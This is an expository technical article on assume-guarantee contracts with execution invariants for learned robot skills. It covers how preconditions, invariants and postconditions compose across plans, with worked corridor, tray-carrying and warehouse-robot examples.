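# Assume-guarantee contracts with invariants for learned robot skills and options

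## What a skill contract says and why it needs an invariant

In robotics, a skill is an action that lasts for some time, such as docking with a charger, opening a door or driving the length of a corridor. A robot with a library of skills can plan a long task by choosing which skill to run next, without planning individual motor commands. A skill contract formally specifies the states from which a skill may start (the precondition), the states the robot will not leave while the skill runs (the execution invariant) and the states in which the skill will end (the postcondition). It also specifies the conditions in the surroundings under which all this holds. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have attached preconditions and postconditions to code since the late 1960s. Robots also need the invariant because a robot can do damage while a skill is running, even if the skill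 meets its precondition and postcondition.

The controller in a learned skill is usually a neural network, called a policy, that turns the robot's current state (positions, speeds, perhaps camera images) into a motor command many times a second. Engineers train it on human demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to collect more of a numerical reward. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for distrusting such networks: they are hard to interpret, they generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and small malicious changes to the input can disrupt them. Because an engineer cannot easily read a network to find out what it does, as they could with a hand-written docking routine, someone has to write down the intended behaviour separately and check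 the network against it.

### Options and decision points

The option is the standard form of a skill in reinforcement learning. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option as an initiation set of states in which it is available, a policy π, and a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of their examples is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The initiation set contains the states in which the charger is within sight, and β equals 1 once the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

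An option runs as a loop in which the policy picks a command, the world moves to its next state, and β determines whether the option stops or continues. The planner chooses again only after the option stops. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this scheme call-and-return in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, and note that it can reduce hundreds of motor commands to a handful of decisions. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the saving by planning routes through a grid of four rooms. With options that led from room to room, two rounds of calculation gave every cell an accurate value, while two rounds with single moves reached only the cells within two steps of the goal.

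Planning this way requires a model of each option. For every start state, the model gives only the likely end states, discounted by how long the option takes to reach them, and the expected total reward along the way. Sutton and colleagues describe each option at this level of planning as an "indivisible, opaque unit".

### A collision between two checks

Suppose a corridor is 10 m long and 2 m wide. A trolley stands against the left wall between the 4 m and 5 m marks and sticks out 60 cm. A round robot with a radius of 30 cm has a skill that drives it from the 1 m mark to the 9 m mark at 0.5 m/s. The skill issues ten commands a second, so a run takes about 160 steps. Let $y$ be the distance from the right wall to the robot's centre. To clear the trolley, the robot has to keep $y$ below 1.1 m as it passes.

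On one run, the robot drifts to $y = 1.2$ m under the network's control, clips the trolley, pushes it aside and continues to the 9 m mark. The planner checked that the robot was at the start before the run, at the goal after it, and touching nothing both times. Both checks were correct, but they covered only 2 of the run's 161 states, and the collision occurred in one of the others.

Adding a collision penalty to the reward would not give the planner the missing information, because the option's expected total reward combines that penalty with other terms. Suppose a collision subtracts 100 points and each time step subtracts 0.05. Without discounting, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a collision lowers the expected total by 1 point, and so do 20 extra steps of careful driving. The planner cannot tell the two apart from the total alone.

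The termination condition comes closer to an invariant, but it does not keep the robot inside the initiation set. In the docking example, β equals 1 everywhere outside that set, so the option stops once the robot has left it. For options whose decisions depend only on the current state, Sutton and colleagues find it natural to assume that the option continues only in states where it could also have started. Under that convention, every state of the run except the last lies in the initiation set, but the last can lie anywhere, including up against the trolley.

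A planner can also reconsider at every step, and Sutton and colleagues show how: it interrupts an option whenever switching has a higher expected value than carrying on. That shortens the blind stretch, though Klissarov and colleagues point out that more frequent deliberation costs more computation. The comparison is still between expected rewards, and a robot already sliding towards the trolley may have no command left that avoids it. So the standard option has a place for the start and a place for the stopping rule, and no slot for a condition on everything in between. (Some robot skill languages, such as the one from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, do reserve one.)

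### The contract

Let $s_t$ be the state at time step $t$, and let $w_t$ stand for whatever the surroundings do at that step: a slipping wheel, a gust, a person walking past. The next state depends on the current state, on the policy's command and on the surroundings, so $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t), w_t)$. A skill satisfies the contract $(P, I, Q)$ with time bound $T$, under the environment assumption $A$, if

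$$\forall s_0 \in P,\ \forall w \in A,\ \exists\, \tau \le T:\quad s_\tau \in Q \ \text{ and } \ s_t \in I \ \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which the skill stops. In words: from every start state in $P$, and for every behaviour of the surroundings that $A$ allows, the run reaches $Q$ within $T$ steps and stays in $I$ until then, end points included. If the policy makes random choices, the draws can count as part of $w$, and the condition then has to hold for every draw. A weaker contract asks only for a high probability.

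The same condition fits in one line of temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Its "until" operator $\mathcal{U}$ requires one condition to hold at every moment until a second becomes true, and the version for continuous time that Manganaris and colleagues describe adds a time window:

$$P \wedge A \ \Rightarrow\ I \ \mathcal{U}_{[0,T]}\ (I \wedge Q).$$

The second $I$ is there because "until" on its own drops the first condition at the very moment the second comes true.

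For the corridor robot the parts might read as follows.

| Part | In the corridor | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | at rest within 20 cm of the 1 m mark, $y$ between 0.6 and 0.8 m | the caller, before the start |
| $A$ | the trolley stays put, nobody enters the lane, wheel slip moves the robot sideways by at most 1 cm per step | whoever controls the surroundings |
| $I$ | between the 0.5 m and 9.5 m marks, $y$ between 0.4 and 1.0 m | the skill, at every step |
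| $Q$ | at rest within 20 cm of the 9 m mark | the skill, at the end |
| $T$ | 200 steps | the skill |

The run that clipped the trolley violates this contract as soon as $y$ passes 1.0 m, some way before the impact. The lane leaves a 10 cm margin on either side. This margin also allows for movement between time steps, since the formula covers only the states at the steps and the robot travels 5 cm in the tenth of a second between them.

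The definition does not require $I$ to be safe. If $I$ contains every possible state, any skill that arrives on time satisfies the contract, even if it collides with something on the way. The task as a whole permits some set $S$ of states (here, those in which the robot touches neither wall nor trolley), and the contract is useful only if $I$ lies inside $S$. A narrower $I$ guarantees more to the caller but is harder for the skill to maintain. A wider $P$ also makes the contract stronger, because it requires less of the caller. The caller usually meets $P$ by choosing a previous skill that ends inside it.

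Burns, Hayes and Jones (2019), in *Deriving specifications of control programs for cyber physical systems*, hold that control software has no further obligations once its surroundings break $A$. If someone rolls the trolley into the lane at step 80, the robot may drive into it without breaching the contract. The paper proposes stacking several contracts to address this. Under strong assumptions the system must provide its full function, under weaker ones perhaps only the safety-critical part, and under the weakest a safe stop. For the corridor, a second contract could allow for people moving in the lane at walking speed and require only that the robot stop without touching them.

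Suppose the robot leaves its lane at step 60 and the trolley moves at step 100. Over the whole run, the implication "if $A$ then the rest" holds because $A$ turned out false, even though the robot left its lane before the trolley moved. This loophole is harmless in a proof over all behaviours of the surroundings, as long as the surroundings could always have kept satisfying $A$ after step 60. The policy's actions can't depend on future events, so the robot would also have left its lane in a run where $A$ held throughout, and the proof would fail on that run. The loophole does matter when judging a single recorded run, and the sensible rule there is that the skill must maintain $I$ for as long as $A$ has held so far.

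### Where the parts come from

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), introduced the notation P{Q}R, where Q is the program: if P is true before the program starts, R is true when it finishes. Later authors mostly write {P} C {Q}, with Q for the postcondition, as in the skill contract. Klissarov and colleagues draw the parallel with options, matching the initiation set to the precondition, the policy to the program and the termination condition to the postcondition. The third match is loose because a termination condition determines when an option stops, and an option can stop in the wrong place. In the four-room grid, one move in three goes in an unintended direction, and an option that heads for one hallway also terminates if the robot ends up in the other. Neither a Hoare triple nor an option specifies what must stay true during the run.

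Hoare's triples constrain only the states before and after a program runs. That is enough for a program that runs alone, since nobody reads its variables until the end, and a wrong value halfway through does no harm. The triples also guarantee the result only if the program terminates, which logicians call partial correctness. *Unifying Model Execution and Deductive Verification with Interaction Trees in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) describes total correctness as partial correctness plus termination. A robot that circles in its lane forever is partially correct because it never terminates. The bound $T$ is stricter than termination and has the practical advantage that a finite recording can show a violation. Here, 200 steps without arrival are enough, whereas no finite recording can refute a promise to arrive eventually. A timer alone does not meet the bound. Sutton and colleagues allow options that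 time out, but an option that times out in mid-corridor has stopped without reaching $Q$.

A program's intermediate states began to matter when programs started to share memory. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), added two conditions to Hoare's precondition and postcondition. A rely-condition limits the changes that other programs may make to the shared variables while this one runs. A guarantee-condition limits the changes this program may make, so that other programs see only permitted changes whenever they read the variables. A robot's intermediate states matter for a similar reason, since it can encounter a wall or a bystander in any of them. Burns and colleagues apply rely-conditions to physical quantities, for example a maximum rate at which a speed can change, which engineers can use to decide how often to sample a sensor.

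The environment assumption $A$ is effectively a rely-condition. The invariant $I$ is a simple kind of guarantee-condition that constrains one state at a time, whereas Jones's conditions relate an earlier state to a later one ("this variable never increases"). $I$ can therefore express a limit such as "the battery loses at most 5% of its charge during the skill" only if the state includes the starting charge.

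AI planning developed its own three-part form. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended PDDL, the common language for describing planning problems, with actions that take time. Each condition of such an action is marked "at start", "over all" or "at end". In an action that loads a truck, for instance, the truck has to be at the loading place at the start and over all, and the crane has to be holding the cargo at the end. The crane need not hold the cargo throughout, so a planner may use it for something else in the meantime.

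"Over all" covers the interval without its end points. Fox and Long excluded them so that a truck can drive off at the instant loading finishes. A condition that must hold from the first instant to the last therefore needs all three marks: "at start", "over all" and "at end". A skill contract's invariant includes the end points, because touching the trolley counts even if the robot does it only in its final state.

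A deeper difference is that an "over all" condition, though also called an invariant, is mostly something the action needs from the rest of the plan, which makes it closer to the assumption $A$ than to the invariant $I$. While a rover drives between two waypoints, for example, the route has to remain traversable, and the planner must not schedule anything that would make it impassable. Sometimes the action does bring about its own condition, as when heating a pan of water makes it true that the water is heating, but the language does not distinguish the two cases. The language also does not represent motion that could go wrong. In the rover example, the model deletes the rover's old position at the start and adds the new one at the end, so the rover has no position during the drive.

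Engineers who design large systems from separate components use a more general form, the assume-guarantee pair $(A, G)$. In *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023) define $A$ and $G$ as sets of behaviours over time. A controller satisfies the pair if its behaviour lies in $G$ whenever the environment's behaviour lies in $A$. A skill contract is a special case in which $P$ and the environment assumption define $A$, and $I$, $Q$ and $T$ define $G$. In the general form, one contract can replace another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. For example, a driving skill that tolerates 2 cm of wheel slip and keeps to a narrower lane can replace the one in the table without changing the plan.

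The assumption in such a pair must itself be shown to hold. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, state the simplest rule for using such a proof. If one component has the desired property under assumption A, and the rest of the system satisfies A, then the whole system has the property. Their example is a car whose braking system stops it within three seconds after its camera software reports a red light. To prove that the car stops for real red lights, they also need a contract for the neural network that classifies the images, and the one they can offer covers only certain regions of possible images around known examples. The corridor's assumption that nobody enters the lane needs similar support, from either a locked door or a sensor.

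### A promise and a method of proof

"Invariant" has a second meaning in this literature, and much of it conflates the two. The contract promises that if the skill starts in $P$, the robot stays in the execution invariant $I$ until the skill ends. An inductive invariant is a set $J$ that the controlled system cannot leave in one step. For every state $s$ in $J$ in which the skill is still running, and every disturbance $w$ that $A$ allows, $f(s, \pi(s), w)$ is also in $J$. Such a set lets us prove a statement about whole runs by checking single steps. If $P \subseteq J \subseteq I$, then the run starts in $J$ and each step keeps it there, so it never leaves $I$.

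The converse does not hold, because the corridor robot may keep to its lane on every run even if the lane is not an inductive invariant. Suppose the robot is at $y = 0.99$ m and moving sideways towards the trolley at 0.3 m/s. This state belongs to $I$, which restricts only position, but a tenth of a second later the robot is outside the lane at 1.02 m. If the skill never reaches such a state from $P$, it still keeps its promise, but a checker that tests the lane one step at a time will reject the lane. The usual fix is to look for a smaller set inside the lane. One candidate is the set of states from which the robot can still stop its sideways motion before crossing the edge, roughly $y + v^2/2a \le 1.0$ for a sideways speed $v$ towards the trolley and a braking rate $a$. Whether this set is inductive depends on whether the network actually brakes there. A failed one-step check therefore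 does not show that the skill is unsafe, since the checker may have tried the wrong set.

The confusion goes back to loops in ordinary programs. Hoare reasons about a loop by finding a statement that each pass preserves, though it need not hold during a pass. His example divides $x$ by $y$ by repeated subtraction, with remainder $r$ and quotient $q$, and the preserved statement is $x = r + yq$. Take $x = 7$ and $y = 2$, so that $r = 7$ and $q = 0$ at the start. The program first lowers $r$ to 5, which makes the right-hand side 5 and the statement false. It then raises $q$ to 1, which makes the statement true again. A planner that runs one skill after another is also a loop, with one skill per pass. If an engineer uses Hoare's loop invariant for the planner, the condition holds between skills but may fail while a skill is running, as it did beside the trolley.

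Jones's version is closer to what a robot needs. In his main example, several programs search an array in parallel for the first element with some property, and a shared variable records the lowest index found so far. His "dynamic invariant" includes the condition that this variable has never risen since the start. He checks that the invariant holds initially and that it survives every step the searching programs may take and every change their surroundings may make. The one-step test for $J$ is the same check with wheel slip in place of the surroundings' changes.

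Even a perfect inductive invariant proves only part of the contract. If the network keeps the corridor robot parked at the 1 m mark, the robot stays in the lane but never reaches $Q$, so arrival within $T$ steps needs a separate argument.

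## How a plan inherits safety from the contracts of its skills

A plan is safe if the robot stays in the safe set $S$ at every step of every skill. Analysing every plan as one long motion is impractical, since ten skills already allow 100,000 different plans of five skills each. With contracts, engineers prove once that each skill meets its contract, and the planner then only has to compare sets.

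### The sequence rule

Let a plan run skills 1 to $n$ in order, where skill $k$ has the contract $(P_k, I_k, Q_k)$ and the time bound $T_k$. The robot stays in $S$ for the whole plan if four conditions hold:

- the start state lies in $P_1$;
- $Q_k \subseteq P_{k+1}$ at every handover;
- $I_k \subseteq S$ for every skill;
- the environment assumption $A$ holds throughout.

The proof is by induction on the number of finished skills. Skill 1 starts in $P_1$ and $A$ holds, so by its contract the robot stays in $I_1$, which lies inside $S$, and stops in $Q_1$ within $T_1$ steps. Suppose the robot has finished $k$ skills without leaving $S$ and has stopped in $Q_k$. That state also lies in $P_{k+1}$, so the contract of skill $k+1$ applies, and the robot stays in $I_{k+1}$ and stops in $Q_{k+1}$. After $n$ skills the robot is in $Q_n$, at most $T_1 + \dots + T_n$ steps after the start, and has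 stayed in $S$ throughout.

The argument holds only if skill $k+1$ starts in exactly the state where skill $k$ stopped. If the planner computes for two seconds while the robot coasts at 0.5 m/s, the robot travels a metre without a contract. The pause must therefore also be a skill, with its own contract for standing still.

Roboticists used the handover condition before they used the word "contract". *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) recounts how Burridge and colleagues chained the controllers of a juggling robot so that the goal set of one lay inside the region from which the next could succeed. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) applies the idea to funnels. A funnel gives a set of states for each moment of a manoeuvre, and the robot stays within these sets despite disturbances. Two funnels compose if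 the end set of one lies inside the start set of the other, and the result is again a funnel. Skill contracts compose in the same way. A whole plan satisfies the contract $(P_1,\ I_1 \cup \dots \cup I_n,\ Q_n)$, so a planner can store a plan that works and use it as a single skill. The same argument can be applied to driving a racing car round a track one segment at a time.

### Two turns in a row

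Suppose a robot uses two skills, "straight" and "turn", to drive through a building. Let $x$ be its distance from the centre line in metres, and let $S = [-0.5, 0.5]$.

| Skill | $P$ | $I$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | $[-0.1, 0.1]$ | $[-0.2, 0.2]$ | $[-0.05, 0.05]$ |
| turn | $[-0.08, 0.08]$ | $[-0.4, 0.4]$ | $[-0.1, 0.1]$ |

Both invariants lie inside $S$, so only the handovers between skills can fail. A plan that takes two corners in a row with two turns fails the sequence rule, because a turn may end at $x = 0.1$, which is 2 cm outside the region where the next turn may start. The contract does not limit what a turn does if it starts there.

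Putting a straight between the turns fixes the problem. A turn ends within 0.1 m of the centre line, which just meets the straight's starting requirement. The straight ends within 0.05 m, which is 3 cm inside the 0.08 m limit for starting the second turn. For example, the robot might start at 0.06 m, swing out to 0.35 m in the first turn, end it at 0.09 m, settle to $-0.02$ m on the straight and then take the second turn.

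Two turns in a row may still avoid hitting a wall, despite the rejection. The robot may end most of its turns within 0.08 m, and a turn from 0.1 m may go well, but nobody has proved that it does.

### Branches and loops

A planner that measures $x$ after the first turn can start the second turn at once if $|x| \le 0.08$, and run a straight first only if it is not. When a plan branches on a test $b$ after skill $k$, the handover condition requires $Q_k \cap b$ to lie in the precondition of the skill on the "yes" side and $Q_k \setminus b$ to lie in the precondition of the skill on the "no" side. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, the planner has to test for $|x| \le 0.07$ instead.

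For a loop, the planner needs a set $L$ that contains the state at the start of each pass. If every pass that starts in $L$ also ends in $L$, and all the handovers within a pass are sound, then any number of passes is safe. For example, suppose a robot circles a block by repeating a turn and then a straight, with $L = [-0.05, 0.05]$. It starts each turn within 0.05 m of the centre line, ends each straight within 0.05 m of it, and never goes further than 0.4 m from it. $L$ is Hoare's loop invariant, and the execution invariants cover the time between handovers. $L$ does not establish that the robot ever leaves the loop. The planner also needs a bound on the number of passes for that, such as a count of the corners still to come.

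Since each handover involves only two skills, an engineer can check all pairs in advance and draw an arrow from one skill to another wherever the first skill's $Q$ lies inside the second's $P$. In the example, three of the four pairs pass, and only a turn followed by another turn fails. Any path along the arrows is a safe plan, provided that it starts in the $P$ of its first skill and $A$ holds. Ten skills need 100 comparisons, however long the plans are.

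### Interruption

This assumes that each skill runs to its end. But a planner may interrupt a skill early, as Sutton and colleagues allow, and a person stepping into the corridor may force a switch at any moment. If skill $k$ can stop at any point, $Q_k$ may not hold when the next skill starts. The robot may be anywhere in $I_k$, so the condition becomes $I_k \subseteq P_{\text{next}}$.

Neither skill in the example passes. The robot can be 0.2 m off the centre line when the planner interrupts a straight, and 0.4 m off when it interrupts a turn, but neither skill may start beyond 0.1 m. One remedy is a third skill, "recentre", with $P = [-0.4, 0.4]$, $I = [-0.45, 0.45]$ and $Q = [-0.05, 0.05]$. It can take over from either of the others at any time. The planner cannot safely restart recentre partway through, because the robot may by then be at 0.43 m, which is outside $P$. Restarting at any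 time would be safe only if $I$ lay inside $P$, and since $P$ always lies inside $I$, the two would have to be equal. For a policy that depends only on the current state, such an $I$ is also an inductive invariant, because every state in it is a permitted start and so the next state is also in $I$.

A planner that can choose when to switch skills needs a weaker condition. It can wait until the robot's current state lies in the next skill's $P$, though waiting doesn't help in an emergency. Behavior trees, which organise a robot's actions in a hierarchy and recheck it at short intervals, use an intermediate rule. In a sequence of two subtrees, the second acts only while the state is in the first's success region. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) proves that the sequence avoids an obstacle region, whatever else the second subtree does, if the second moves the state by less than a distance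 $d$ per step and the first can start safely from anywhere within $d$ of its success region. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) uses the same lemma to allow a neural network as the second subtree. In the corridor, an unproven network could drive while $|x| \le 0.07$, with "straight" ready to take over, if the network always moved the robot sideways by less than 3 cm per step.

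### Wide and narrow preconditions

Engineers could also make turn after turn legal by changing the turn's contract by 2 cm, either widening $P$ to $[-0.1, 0.1]$ or tightening $Q$ to $[-0.08, 0.08]$. Either change requires a new proof. With a wider $P$, they must show that a turn from 0.1 m still stays within 0.4 m and ends within 0.1 m, which the network may not do. A narrow $P$ makes the turn's proof easier because it contains fewer starts, but it makes the proofs of the skills that come before harder because those skills have to end more precisely.

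The trade is easy to see with a single coordinate, but a real turn also needs bounds on heading, speed and perhaps the load, and an overlap in $x$ does not help if the heading is wrong. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* notes that the overlap between controllers' start regions is hard to estimate for robots with many state variables, and that enlarging the regions helps. Widening $P$ during training is therefore often worthwhile, at least for skills that a planner will call from many places.

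### What a skill leaves unchanged

Suppose the robot carries a cup down the corridor and the skill after "straight" is "pour", which may start only if the gripper holds the cup. The contract for "straight" mentions only $x$, so its postcondition $Q$, as a set of full states, includes states with the cup on the floor as well as states with the cup in the gripper. $Q$ therefore does not lie inside the precondition of "pour", and the sequence rule rejects an ordinary plan.

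The planner can't safely assume that everything a contract omits stays unchanged, because a learned policy can satisfy a contract about $x$ and still open the gripper on the way. The contract therefore has to include the cup. Since $P$, $I$ and $Q$ each constrain one state at a time, expressing "the gripper ends as it began" requires two contracts, one with the cup held in $P$, $I$ and $Q$, and one with the gripper empty in all three.

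AI researchers know this as the frame problem. Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, met it when they translated robot skills into temporal logic. Their program learns predicates from sensor data, including raw images, and writes each skill's conditions as formulas over them. One formula forbids a skill $a$ from running in the next step unless one of the combinations of predicates that make up its precondition is true there. Another describes its possible outcomes $j$:

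$$\Box\Big[\,a \rightarrow \bigvee_{j}\Big(\bigwedge_{\sigma \in \mathrm{True}_j} \bigcirc\sigma \ \wedge \bigwedge_{\sigma \in \mathrm{False}_j} \neg\bigcirc\sigma \ \wedge \bigwedge_{\sigma \in \mathrm{Stay}_j} (\sigma \leftrightarrow \bigcirc\sigma)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\Box$ means "always" and $\bigcirc$ means "in the next step". Whenever $a$ runs, one of its outcomes follows: some predicates become true, some become false, and those in the "stay" set keep their value. The "stay" set is needed because the planner treats the surroundings as an opponent who picks the worst outcome. Without this set, the opponent could change any unmentioned predicate, and hardly any plan would work.

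If no strategy achieves the task against this opponent, the program looks for a repair. It can suggest a new skill, extra states from which an existing skill should be able to start, or outcomes to remove from an existing skill. In the corridor, the last two repairs would widen the turn's $P$ and tighten its $Q$. Pacheck and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Baxter robot that moves blocks and pushes plates, and on a Kinova arm that handles vials. Their encoding has no counterpart of $I$. A skill's outcome follows in the next logical step, so a rule such as "never enter the left half of the table" applies to the states before and after a skill but not to the arm's motion between them.

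### Skills that run at the same time

A robot often drives and holds a tray at once. The two skills then run side by side, and the useful form is the assume-guarantee pair $(A, G)$ of sets of behaviours. It helps to count every behaviour outside $A$ as part of $G$, because a component owes nothing once its assumption fails. Contracts in this form are called saturated. For them, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, use these definitions, with $\neg$ for the complement:

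$$C_1 \preccurlyeq C_2 \iff A_1 \supseteq A_2 \ \text{ and } \ G_1 \subseteq G_2$$

$$C_1 \otimes C_2 = (A_{12}, G_{12}), \quad \text{where } \ G_{12} = G_1 \cap G_2 \ \text{ and } \ A_{12} = \neg G_{12} \cup (A_1 \cap A_2)$$

A contract $C_1$ refines $C_2$, written $C_1 \preccurlyeq C_2$, when $C_1$ can replace $C_2$. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) proves that any system satisfying $C_1$ then also satisfies $C_2$.

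The operation $\otimes$ composes two contracts. Both guarantees hold in the result, and the combined assumption can be weaker because one component can guarantee what the other assumes. Suppose a camera skill reports people's positions correctly if the lights are on, and a driving skill keeps its distance from people if those reports are correct. Together they only need the lights to be on, because the camera skill then provides the correct reports that the driving skill needs.

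### Circular assumptions

The tray is harder because each skill relies on the other's guarantee. The driving skill keeps its acceleration within a limit as long as the load stays centred, because a shifted load upsets the steering. The arm keeps the load centred as long as the acceleration stays within that limit. If $a$ means "acceleration within the limit throughout" and $\ell$ means "load centred throughout", the contracts are $(\ell,\ a \vee \neg\ell)$ and $(a,\ \ell \vee \neg a)$. If the robot exceeds the limit at the same instant as the load slides, both assumptions are false, so both contracts hold even though the tray falls.

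The formula for composition gives the same answer. The joint guarantee is "$a$ and $\ell$ are both true or both false", and the joint assumption is "$a$ or $\ell$". The assumption excludes the accident, but nobody outside the robot can make it true, since $a$ and $\ell$ depend on the robot's own skills.

Control theorists distinguish cascades, in which influence runs one way, from feedback loops. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that ordinary satisfaction of contracts, which it calls weak, is enough for cascades, and gives a counterexample for feedback. Strong satisfaction fixes this by requiring the guarantee to hold slightly longer than the assumption. Suppose that whenever the load has been centred up to step $t$, the driving skill keeps the acceleration within the limit up to step $t+1$. If both conditions hold up to step $t$,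 the driving skill keeps the acceleration within the limit at $t+1$, and the arm therefore keeps the load centred at $t+1$. By induction, both conditions hold at every step, provided that they hold at the start. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) applies this induction in continuous time over short intervals of equal length. For general networks, *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems* (2022) defines composition using causality, meaning that a component's output cannot depend on inputs it has yet to receive.

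Strong satisfaction requires some safety margin. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022), a component that is merely safe satisfies its contract only weakly. Under mild conditions on the dynamics and the safe set, a component satisfies its contract strongly if it is robustly safe, meaning it stays safe under a small extra disturbance. A driving skill that only just respects its limit may therefore be safe on its own but fail to support a safety guarantee when connected in a loop with other components.

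Engineers can divide the proof along the same lines. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) search for a separate inductive invariant for each component under its contract, and the conjunction of these is an inductive invariant of the whole system. They apply this to database protocols rather than robots, and they semi-automatically verified an industrial MongoDB protocol that no existing automatic method could handle. Each action in such a specification lists the variables it leaves unchanged, for the same reason that the driving contract has to mention the cup.

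### The contract of a missing component

Often all parts of a robot exist except one, and someone has to tell its builder what to build. If $C_1$ is the contract for the whole system and $C_2$ the contract of the parts that exist, the answer is the quotient:

$$C_1 / C_2 = (A_q, G_q), \quad \text{where } \ A_q = A_1 \cap G_2 \ \text{ and } \ G_q = \neg A_q \cup (A_2 \cap G_1)$$

The new component may assume that the environment meets the system's assumptions and that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must provide the system's guarantees, $G_1$, and keep the existing parts' assumptions, $A_2$, true. The quotient $C_1/C_2$ is the most permissive contract that works, because a component contract $C$ satisfies $C_2 \otimes C \preccurlyeq C_1$ exactly when $C \preccurlyeq C_1/C_2$.

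*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends the open-source tool Pacti to contracts in temporal logic. Its example is a car with emergency braking. One second from now, the car's speed must be at most $d - 1$ metres per second, where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle in metres, so that a metre remains after the next second of driving. The car follows speed commands to within 0.5 metres per second, so the quotient for the missing supervisor includes a limit of $d - 1.5$ metres per second on the commanded speed.

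In its moving mode, the car needs commands of at least 2 m/s, but the existing supervisor could command less when no warning is active and an obstacle is 15 to 20 m away. The contract for the car composed with the supervisor therefore assumes that an obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever no warning is active, which neither component's contract states. The tool sometimes returns a stricter quotient than necessary because exact results can fall outside the fragment of logic it handles.

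People easily forget $A_2$, and Damera and colleagues measured the effect of leaving it out. Their simulated warehouse robot has to cross open floor, stay 0.40 m clear of a worker who walks across its path, and come to rest at a dock within 90 seconds. Perception, localisation and the drive are fixed, and the controller that turns a route into speed and turning commands is missing. Each fixed part assumes a limit on turning. Perception, for example, assumes at most 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view, because faster turning misaligns the camera image and the laser scan. The quotient contains all three limits, none of which appear in a description of the mission alone.

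The researchers then rewrote the quotient in terms of signals the controller can observe, with allowances for late and inaccurate reports, and checked a menu of 384 controller designs against it. The rewritten quotient admitted 12 designs, all of which kept the system's contract when the fixed parts performed as badly as their own contracts allow. A requirement that stated only the mission and assumed the other parts were ideal admitted 112, of which 88 broke the system's contract under those conditions. One of the 88, which a language model had picked from the menu, still passed all 30 standard trials. The researchers also searched for a setting where the fixed parts worked near the limits of their contracts, and in that setting the same design broke the clearance in 6 of 22 trials and came within 0.14 m of the worker.

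The rewritten requirement excluded at least 12 other available designs that were also safe. When the researchers doubled the permitted delay in perception and repeated the test on 288 of the designs, 12 were still safe but none met the requirement. The algebra also ignores causality. Localisation assumes slow turning during the two seconds before every stop, which a controller can ensure exactly only if it knows in advance when it will stop. The researchers' reference controller avoids this problem by never turning faster than 0.8 rad/s.

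### Rules that a plan does not inherit

The sequence rule shows that every state of a run lies in $S$, but many safety requirements can't be stated that way. A hospital robot may have to pass a disinfection point between two wards, so whether it is allowed in the second ward depends on where it has been. Limits on totals are another example. If each of ten skills uses at most 5% of a full battery, the plan may use 50%, which can break a limit that no single skill comes near. And if each skill meets its guarantee only with high probability, the probability that they all do falls as the plan grows, because the probabilities multiply.

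The usual solution is to include the relevant history in the state. A monitor, which is a small automaton that reads events and stores this history, might keep one bit for "disinfected since the last ward". The safe set is then defined over pairs of physical state and monitor state, and the sequence rule applies to those pairs. Each skill needs a contract for every monitor state in which it may run, so ten independent bits can require up to 1,024 contracts per skill.

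The learned options in *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) have this limit. The framework splits a task into what must happen ("shop, collect the child, go home") and what must never happen ("drive into the lake"), and trains one option for each subgoal. A planner can recombine the options for a new task after only 10 to 50 rounds of retraining, but it can recombine only the subgoals. The safety rules are built into each option during training, and because the options are trained separately, a rule cannot depend on how far the task has progressed. The framework therefore cannot enforce "no motorways once the child is in the car", because the option for driving home does not depend on whether the child is on board.

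They work around this by adding a duplicate of the event "child collected" that may appear in the safety rules, training each option for every state of the safety automaton, and passing the automaton's current state to the next option at each handover. The passed state plays the same role as the monitor bit, and it adds work for the planner, which now has to learn how likely each option is to end in each automaton state.

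Even the simple "never" rules are weaker here than an execution invariant. The penalty for breaking one is finite, while the penalty for failing the task is infinite, so the optimal policy drives through the lake if that is the only way home. Araki and colleagues point out that ending a training run at the first violation puts obeying the rule ahead of completing the task.

### GARV

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a recent plan checker, applies a monitor to the part of a plan between decision points. For a command such as "go to the hall", the planner lists one event, arrival in the hall. A monitor that reads only this list accepts it, even though the shortest route may lead through a construction area that the robot must not enter.

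GARV therefore requires an action contract for every command, which consists of all the routes through a map of regions that the robot's navigation software might take and all the events along them. GARV explores combinations of the current region, the monitor's state and the position in the plan. If none breaks the rule, it certifies the plan. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule or, if the planner can dictate the route, the optimal safe one. GARV can check rules about history because its routes specify the order of the regions, whereas an execution invariant would give only the regions the robot may occupy.

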